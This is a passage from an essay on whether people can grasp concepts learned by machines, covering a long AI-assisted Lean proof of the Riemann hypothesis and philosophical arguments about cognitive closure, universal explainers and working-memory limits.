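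*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage et al., 2019) tested which features of an explanation demand the most effort from people. Participants answered questions using sets of if–then rules that varied in length, in how often the same conditions recurred, and in how many newly defined concepts they contained. New concepts slowed people down the most, though they still mostly answered correctly. This fits the view of Halford and colleagues that a chunk saves effort only after repeated experience with it. Someone meeting a new term has to keep its definition in mind along with everything else. Short experiments therefore tend to understate what people could learn from an explanation that introduces good new concepts, because they measure the effort of learning the concepts but not the later benefit.

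### A proof in 17 million lines

AI-written proofs test comprehension on a much larger scale. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and many people consider it the most important problem in mathematics. The release consisted of 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines in total (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

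Outside mathematicians soon confirmed that the code compiles, proves the stated theorem, and does not rely on an error in Lean itself. Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that these checks do not explain the proof.

Alpöge did not publish a version for human readers. He first put its length at more than 250,000 pages, but *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this figure a joke and that the real length is about 60,000 pages. Reading that many pages at ten a day would take more than 16 years.

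The Riemann proof is the closest real case so far to the 100,000-page idea in the LessWrong discussion. Unlike the proof, that idea was supposed to have no useful shorter version. Five days after the proof's release, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein reports that the shorter proof passed every check. It rewrites the original argument, so most of the first proof's 17 million lines were unnecessary, as Alpöge had suspected.

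A proof with fewer lines is not always easier to read. Sernau's group also posted an edition meant to be readable, which has about 300,000 lines, four times as many as the compact one. Both are far too long for a person to read the way they would read a paper.

A mathematician would also have to learn less than the length of the code suggests, because a formal proof spells out steps and background that experts take for granted. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had about 13 million lines in August 2026, although mathematicians have understood a proof of the theorem since the 1990s.

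Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has written and posted a 265-page guide to the Riemann proof with the help of three AI systems. It derives the hypothesis mainly from one inequality, which it reduces to 13 statements in the language of classical number theory. The guide does not yet fully prove any of the 13, but it shows how chunking might work here. A reader could treat each statement as a unit, learn how the 13 fit together, and study the reasons for each one separately.

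### Whether anyone will understand it

Some scholars think proofs like this one miss the point of mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something people can share, follow and learn from. Until recently, nobody could prove a new theorem without grasping the main ideas that make it true. Other mathematicians could then discuss those ideas, use them elsewhere and, at least in principle, check the proof for themselves.

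Their argument is about what mathematicians should want from a proof, so it could be right even if people could learn this one with enough work. Landymore similarly reports that many mathematicians doubt the value of AI proofs that nobody fully understands. But his article appeared eight days after the release, and specialists often need months to absorb a long proof by another person, so a lack of understanding at that point shows very little.

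Other mathematicians and scientists expect understanding to come later. Torres summarises several early reactions. Konstantin Kakaes, a journalist at *Quanta Magazine*, wrote that mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected that extracting its ideas would take years. Tao ranked three AI-assisted results announced on the same day by how "digested" they were. He ranked a proof about fluid flow, which people could read, as the most digested and the Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean, as the least. A proof can become more digested as people rewrite it.

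The breadth of the argument may be a greater obstacle than its length. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told *Quanta* that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Each area of that work has its own concepts, which specialists spend years turning into chunks, and few people, if any, have mastered them all. Mathematicians could share the work, as they already do with long human proofs, each learning some parts thoroughly and relying on others for the rest. Together they would understand the whole, but no one person would have an overview unless the parts had short, accurate summaries.

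A reader could understand a written proof that the computer never checked. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof. People who write guides to the Riemann proof will have to make sure their explanations match the code.

Machines also produce some results that people can study by reading a paper. Anthropic reports that Claude failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis in an earlier attempt but found a related result and wrote it up as a paper. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman then studied the paper to understand the new result and how it relates to earlier work.

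## Cognitive closure and universal explainers

Teaching experiments cannot settle whether some concepts will always be out of reach, because a better explanation might succeed where earlier ones failed, and people who learn one concept might still fail to learn a harder one. Philosophers have therefore looked for general arguments. Some argue from human biology that certain concepts must be beyond us. The physicist David Deutsch argues from the theory of computation that people can understand anything that has an explanation.

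### The argument from other animals

Colin McGinn introduced the term cognitive closure in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989). A kind of mind is closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts could not lead it to grasp that property or theory. McGinn argues that minds, like bodies, are products of biology, so each kind has its own strengths and limits. A monkey may grasp something that a rat cannot, and a person something that a monkey cannot, so he thinks we should not expect the human mind to be able to grasp everything. Most closure is relative, meaning that a different kind of mind could solve the problem. For example, armadillos cannot do arithmetic, but people can. Closure is absolute only if no possible mind could solve the problem.

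McGinn's main example is the property of the brain that produces consciousness. We can study consciousness by introspection, which shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain. We can also study the brain with our senses, which show us only things arranged in space. When scientists infer things they can't see, they tend to model them on things they can, as when they think of molecules as very small objects. McGinn concludes that neither introspection nor studying the brain could ever lead us to the concept of this property.

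The obstacle McGinn describes comes from how we form concepts, not from the number of variables involved. He notes that a bat's experience of echolocation may be simple, yet we cannot form a concept of it. He also thinks that a large increase in general intelligence would not help our descendants explain consciousness if they still formed concepts through introspection and the senses. By contrast, a larger working memory would relieve a limit on how many variables we can relate at once.

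Jerry Fodor made a more general argument in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). Any theory of the mind has to give it some built-in structure, since things without such structure, like bricks, do not learn or believe anything. Fodor could not see how a mind could have a built-in structure without also having limits on what it can believe. He called this condition epistemic boundedness. Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, sets out the argument in steps, roughly as follows:

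1. Human minds have a built-in structure.
2. A mind with a built-in structure can have only some of the possible beliefs.
3. Such a mind must be unable to have some beliefs that are true and important.
4. Therefore some true and important beliefs are beyond human minds.

Vlerick accepts the first two steps but rejects the third.

The linguist Noam Chomsky had already distinguished problems, which are within our cognitive capacities, from mysteries, which are not. In *What Can We Understand?* (2014), he calls the existence of mysteries a truism. He thinks the mind provides a limited range of "admissible hypotheses", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, and must therefore exclude others. He compares the mind to the body, where the genes that allow us to grow arms and legs also prevent us from growing wings. He does not regret these built-in limits, because he thinks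 a mind without any could not develop particular abilities.

### From rats to people

In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, Chomsky (2014) describes a maze that can be solved by turning left at every prime-numbered fork (the second, third, fifth, seventh and so on). He says that rats cannot learn such mazes however much training they get, because they lack the concept of a prime number. By the same reasoning, he expects some things to be mysteries for humans, though not necessarily for other creatures.

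The comparison with rats is a good reason to expect some human limits, since every other species seems to have them and we evolved in the same way. In a maze where the rule is to turn left at prime-numbered forks, a rat might memorise the turns of one short version, but it would not know what to do at the 101st fork. A person who knows what a prime number is can divide 101 by 2, 3, 5 and 7, find that none divides it exactly, and turn left. Each division relates only three variables, so the person doesn't need an unusually large working memory. The advantage comes from having a definition and being able to follow a procedure over many steps.

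Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, suggest that other animals may resemble adding machines, which have rigid limits, while people resemble general-purpose computers. They imagine alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago, who might have reported that humans evolved to handle medium-sized objects at low speeds and so would never understand curved space-time. Human biology has hardly changed since then, but physicists now routinely work with curved space-time.

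History also gives reason for caution about calling particular problems mysteries. McGinn says that John Locke expected the true science of matter to be forever beyond us, and concedes that Locke now seems to have been wrong. Chomsky reads the same history differently. Newton's law of gravity has objects attract each other across empty space, which Newton himself considered absurd. In Chomsky's view, scientists never overcame this difficulty, but gave up trying to make the world itself intelligible and settled for intelligible theories about it.

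Physicists grasp Newton's law of gravity because they can reason explicitly about it. They can explain how its parts relate, for example that doubling the distance between two objects cuts the force to a quarter, and they can say what would follow if the law were different. They may not be able to grasp why the law holds, and Chomsky may be right that nobody can picture how the sun's pull crosses empty space.

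Daniel Dennett objected that naming a question people will supposedly never answer gives them something to investigate. This is a fair warning, but being able to ask a question does not guarantee an answer. McGinn describes an imaginary mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived. The behaviour of objects might puzzle it permanently because it could never form the concept of an atom.

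A concept in a neural network differs from McGinn's missing theory of consciousness because the network has already learned the concept. People do not have to discover it from scratch, and researchers can test the network on as many examples as they like. Even if our minds made certain hypotheses hard to think of, a machine could show them to us, as AlphaZero did with unusual chess moves. We might still be unable to understand them.

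### True theories that nobody finds intuitive

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that McGinn confuses two kinds of failure. Sometimes people cannot produce a true theory of something, and sometimes they have a true theory but cannot grasp it intuitively. This leaves four possibilities:

| | People can grasp the theory intuitively | People cannot grasp it intuitively |
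|---|---|---|
| **People can find the true theory** | Both succeed | Perhaps quantum mechanics |
| **People cannot find the true theory** | They understand a false theory instead | McGinn's view of consciousness |

McGinn supports his view by describing how confused people become when they think about consciousness and the brain. Vlerick and Boudry reply that this confusion shows at most that people would find the true theory unintuitive. For example, quantum mechanics allows a particle to be in a combination of two places at once. Physicists can calculate the consequences very accurately, though many say the idea makes no intuitive sense to them. Conversely, people found it easy to understand the idea that the sun goes round the Earth, which is false.

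A tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube, shows how far explicit reasoning can go without intuition. Joining each corner of one cube to the matching corner of another produces a tesseract. Each cube has 8 corners and 12 edges, so the tesseract has 16 corners and 32 edges, 24 from the cubes and 8 from the new connections. It also has 24 square faces, 12 from the cubes and 12 between matching edges. Someone who follows this reasoning still can't picture a tesseract but can explain its structure and work out the five-dimensional version in the same way.

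A person can grasp a concept without finding it intuitive, but having an accurate model is not enough. Vlerick and Boudry say that understanding the world takes a connected web of accurate ideas, which a person does not gain just by having a file of network weights. Their distinction undermines McGinn's argument from bafflement, but it does not show that people can always come to understand how an accurate model works.

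Intuition can also improve. Boudry and colleagues point out that experts in quantum mechanics often sense that a result is wrong before they can say why, and can estimate an answer before calculating it. Physicists develop this intuition partly by building one analogy on another. Newton explained how a planet stays in orbit by imagining a cannonball fired from a high mountain. Ernest Rutherford later explained the atom by comparing it to planets going round the sun, which worked only because people had become used to the idea behind Newton's analogy.

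### Notation, tools and other people

Vlerick rejects Fodor's third step because different minds can represent the same thing in different ways. One creature might locate a point on a line with a number, such as 0.7 of the way along. Another might say that the point is in the right half, then in the left half of that half, then in the right half of that quarter, and so on. Even if neither could use the other's method, both could represent every part of the line. So even if people can use only some of the possible representations, it does not follow that they can represent only some of the world.

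This reply works well against the claim that limits on thought must leave something out, but it is less helpful with concepts that are too long. A fixed set of rules can translate between any two notations that are general enough to express any computation. If those rules are short, a concept with a short description in a machine's notation also has a fairly short one in ours. But a random table for eight switches has no description much shorter than itself in any notation, except one designed around that table. Changing notation would therefore help people with unfamiliar concepts, but not with long ones.

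Vlerick also objects that Fodor, Chomsky and McGinn judge human capacities by what an unaided mind can do. McGinn once compared our intellectual limits to our inability to fly, but Vlerick points out that we can fly in aeroplanes. A reasonably capable ten-year-old with pencil and paper can solve problems that no adult can solve in their head. Tools can also change how people think. Kant argued that the mind has to conceive of space and time as separate and absolute, but Einstein used mathematics to develop a theory in which they are neither.

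Proving that people are closed to something would therefore require showing that no possible tool could help, including tools not yet invented. Boudry and colleagues think this puts the burden of proof on those who believe in mysteries. That is fair when someone claims to have proved that a question is a permanent mystery. But our inability to predict future tools is not evidence that they will be good enough, and people have to decide now how much to rely on concepts in machines.

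Boudry and colleagues also stress collaboration. They say that no single scientist understands everything involved in the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the scientific community does. Dennett called this "distributed comprehension" and argued that we overlook it because we admire the lone genius who has worked everything out.

Whether a group can grasp a concept that none of its members can depends on how much the members have to tell one another. If eight people each stand at a different switch in the parity example, they can work out whether the light is on by passing one word, "odd" or "even", down the line. Each person can also understand why this works. In the team example, suppose each of the 100 people memorises their own 99 scores. They could rate any proposed team by asking its members for their scores, but nobody could explain why it was good except by reading out the scores.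 Together they would have stored the whole concept, but they would still lack an overview.

Boudry and colleagues say that climate scientists can model the climate because computers do most of the calculation. If the computer counts as part of the group that understands, a scientist and a trained network would together "understand" everything the network has learned. Understanding would then include merely using a machine, which would make the claim that people can understand everything much less interesting.

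### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch goes further than these critics. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that has an explanation. The argument runs as follows:

1. Human thought is a kind of computation. The brain obeys the laws of physics, and a suitable computer can simulate any finite physical system.
2. Given enough time and memory, a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run.
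3. People can do this too, since they can follow any program one step at a time.
4. Other intelligent beings can therefore differ from people only in their speed, their memory and the programs they run.
5. Tools can make up for differences in speed and memory, and people can acquire new ideas.
6. So people can understand whatever any being can explain.

Deutsch thinks that believing something could be permanently incomprehensible to us, even with all the tools we could build, amounts to believing in the supernatural, because such a thing would be beyond explanation.

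Many philosophers dispute the claim that human thought is computation, but that claim matters less here than it may seem to. Even if a computer could simulate human thought, that would not make people universal computers, just as simulating a thermostat does not make the thermostat one. The important claim is that people can follow any program.

That claim is true if people have enough time and paper. When Alan Turing described the first universal computer in 1936, he based it on a person calculating on squared paper. At each step, his machine reads one symbol. That symbol and the machine's current state determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. A universal machine can be very simple. Yurii Rogozhin designed one with four states, six symbols and 22 instructions.

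A person could run Rogozhin's universal Turing machine with a pencil and a list of its instructions. Each instruction has five parts, but the person can look up the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state separately. Each lookup depends only on the current state and symbol, so it relates three variables. People can therefore run any program even if they can relate only about four variables at once. In this respect, Deutsch is right that human minds have no upper limit.

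### Running a program without understanding it

The step from running a program to understanding it is much weaker. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle objected to a similar step by imagining someone who knows no Chinese in a room with a rule book for replying to messages in Chinese. By following the rules, this person could send sensible replies without understanding any of them. Some philosophers answer that the whole system, including the rule book, understands Chinese. Even if they are right, the person doesn't, and the ceiling argument is about what people can grasp.

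A laptop can similarly run a program that imitates an old games console. Everything that happens in the game is in the laptop's memory, but the laptop's calendar app cannot use it. Someone who calculated a neural network's output by hand would be in much the same position. They would have performed every step but might know only the output.

Working through the steps can lead to understanding when they all follow one principle, as with the hallway light. It helps much less when thousands of steps each depend on a different number.

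Deutsch thinks people gain understanding by guessing explanations and criticising them, and he does not equate it with following instructions. His argument therefore requires that people can create any possible explanation, which does not follow from their being able to run any program. If the human mind admits only a limited range of hypotheses, as Chomsky proposes, this ability would be limited.

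Defenders of Deutsch could answer that people can list every possible text in order of length and test each one, so no hypothesis is strictly excluded. But there are about 10³⁰¹ texts of just 1,000 binary digits, far too many to examine, and finding the right text would not guarantee that anyone could understand it.

Chomsky objects on other grounds to Deutsch's claim that the scientific search for better explanations has no bounds. He points out that something can be infinite and still have limits. English has infinitely many sentences, but none of them are Greek. The whole numbers go on forever, but they don't include most numbers on the number line, such as the square root of 2.

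These examples show that an endless series of explanations could still miss some, but they don't rebut the argument from computation. English contains no Greek sentences, yet it can express almost anything a Greek sentence means, and Deutsch needs only this kind of coverage. There are too few whole numbers to label every point on a line, but enough to label every possible computer program, including one that calculates the square root of 2 to any number of digits. If machine concepts are programs, each is among the infinitely many programs that people can write down. It is still an open question whether writing one down allows a person to grasp it.

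The conclusion also depends on what counts as an explanation. If an explanation must be something a person can follow, then by definition people can understand everything that has one. If any true and complete account counts, the list of 4,950 unrelated pair scores explains the quality of every team, but a manager who reads it still has no overview. Deutsch could reply that there is nothing more for any mind to understand. A mind that could compare thousands of scores at once might see immediately that one team was better than another, but it would still be relying on the same scores.

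This reply would preserve his claim about explanation, but machines could still make useful predictions from concepts that people could never summarise, which is a large part of the ceiling argument.

### How much a lifetime allows

Deutsch's argument assumes enough time, and people have little. Calculating a single output of a large neural network by hand would take decades.

A computer could do those steps in well under a second, so the speed of calculation matters only if people have to do the steps themselves. The speed of learning is a greater obstacle. A computer can't learn a concept for somebody, though it can use the concept for them. Future medicine might extend human lives, and humanity lasts much longer than any individual. But each new person has to start learning from the beginning, and can pass on only what others can absorb.

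The time limit matters because the ceiling argument concerns what people can grasp "even after training", and no one could complete training that takes 7,000 years. But a limit that comes only from a lack of time does not show that the human mind is the wrong kind of mind for a concept. It therefore does not support Schwartz's comparison with a cat learning calculus, since a lack of time does not seem to be what stops the cat.

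### Whether notebooks can replace working memory

The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, says that the advantages machines have in speed, working memory and recall are "mostly things humans can also access through externalized cognitive tools". Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience into general knowledge, and believes this efficiency has an upper limit. He compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder, and thinks the human ball is already quite round.

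Towell replies that notebooks and databases store information but don't combine it. A person can write down 500 variables and look up any of them, but can still think about how only a few of them relate at a time. Towell concludes that someone who could consider only seven variables at once could not detect a pattern that involves all 500 and doesn't appear in any smaller group of them.

Parity is a counterexample, because someone who knows the rule can grasp it for 500 switches as easily as for eight. A person can grasp a pattern even if it is hard to discover. Towell is right that such a pattern would be very hard to discover without help, because looking at any smaller group of switches would provide no clue.

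Tools can process information as well as store it. Riegler (1998), in *The end of science*, argues that computers extend science through "externalized deductions", which escape a limit on human reasoning. A computer can combine 500 numbers outside a person's head and return a single result, such as a probability. The person who receives the result cannot see how the 500 numbers produced it, so it works like a chunk that they have never learned to unpack.

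Chollet is therefore largely right about using concepts and checking results, because a person with a computer can do both with little working memory. Towell is closer to the truth about grasping a concept, because the person has to relate its parts themselves. External memory still helps with grasping if there are useful chunks to learn.

Towell's main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of small units called amino acids, often several hundred, and its folded shape depends on how they affect one another. Towell says that AlphaFold considers all these influences at once, which people cannot do.

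To predict a protein's shape, AlphaFold 2 keeps a description of every pair of amino acids and revises it by considering triangles, each made of the pair and a third amino acid. Like every efficient calculation, this one consists of many small steps. A protein with 300 amino acids has 44,850 pairs, and the program revises their descriptions many times. The calculation is hard for a person to follow more because of the number of intermediate results than because of the size of any single step. The predicted shape is easier to grasp, because biologists already describe proteins by larger parts such as spirals and sheets.

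Towell also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method does best on every problem. On this view, evolution has made people good at problems that break into simple parts, and correspondingly bad at others. But the theorem averages over every possible problem, including patternless ones that no learner can handle, like the random table of switch settings. It does not show that machines have an advantage on any particular real-world problem. AlphaFold's success is better evidence of such an advantage.

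### Working memory as a soft limit

Boudry and colleagues distinguish hard limits from soft ones. They think reaching the limits of understanding would be more like walking into a swamp, where each step takes more effort than the last but no particular step is impossible, than like hitting a wall, as people usually imagine. The physicist Max Planck similarly observed that every advance in science makes the next task harder and increases the need to divide up the work.

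Working memory is much better understood as slowing people's grasp of concepts than as putting some concepts permanently out of reach. People can take in only a few new relations at a time, and the time this takes can grow very quickly. But they can recode variables as chunks, work in steps and run any program on paper, so the limit does not rule out any concept in the way that McGinn thinks the limits of introspection and the senses rule out a theory of consciousness.

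The pair scores show how. Suppose a person can permanently memorise 20 scores a day, every day:

| People in the pool | Pair scores | Time to memorise them |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 8 months |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 68 years |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | About 6,800 years |

The concept does not change in kind anywhere in this table. Every score relates only two people, and someone who had learned the first thousand could learn the next in the same way. By McGinn's definition, the human mind is not closed to any of these systems, and Deutsch would say that people could learn them all with enough time. In practice, almost nobody would finish learning the second, and nobody could learn the third, though a small neural network could store it.

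Even a person who had memorised every score would still have to relate them to explain a team's quality. If the scores followed a pattern, a few good chunks might replace centuries of learning. In practice, whether a person can grasp a concept therefore depends much more on whether such chunks exist than on whether the person can hold three, four or seven of them at once.

Chomsky's account also leaves room for a soft limit. He says the structure of the mind must put some ideas out of reach altogether, or make them "too remote" for people to reach in practice. A machine that can search for good explanations might bring some of the remote ideas closer. Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite?* quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who thinks science may reach the limits of what our brains can grasp, perhaps first in trying to understand very complex systems such as the brain. Large neural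 networks are also very complex, but researchers can measure and change every part of them, which they cannot do with a living brain.
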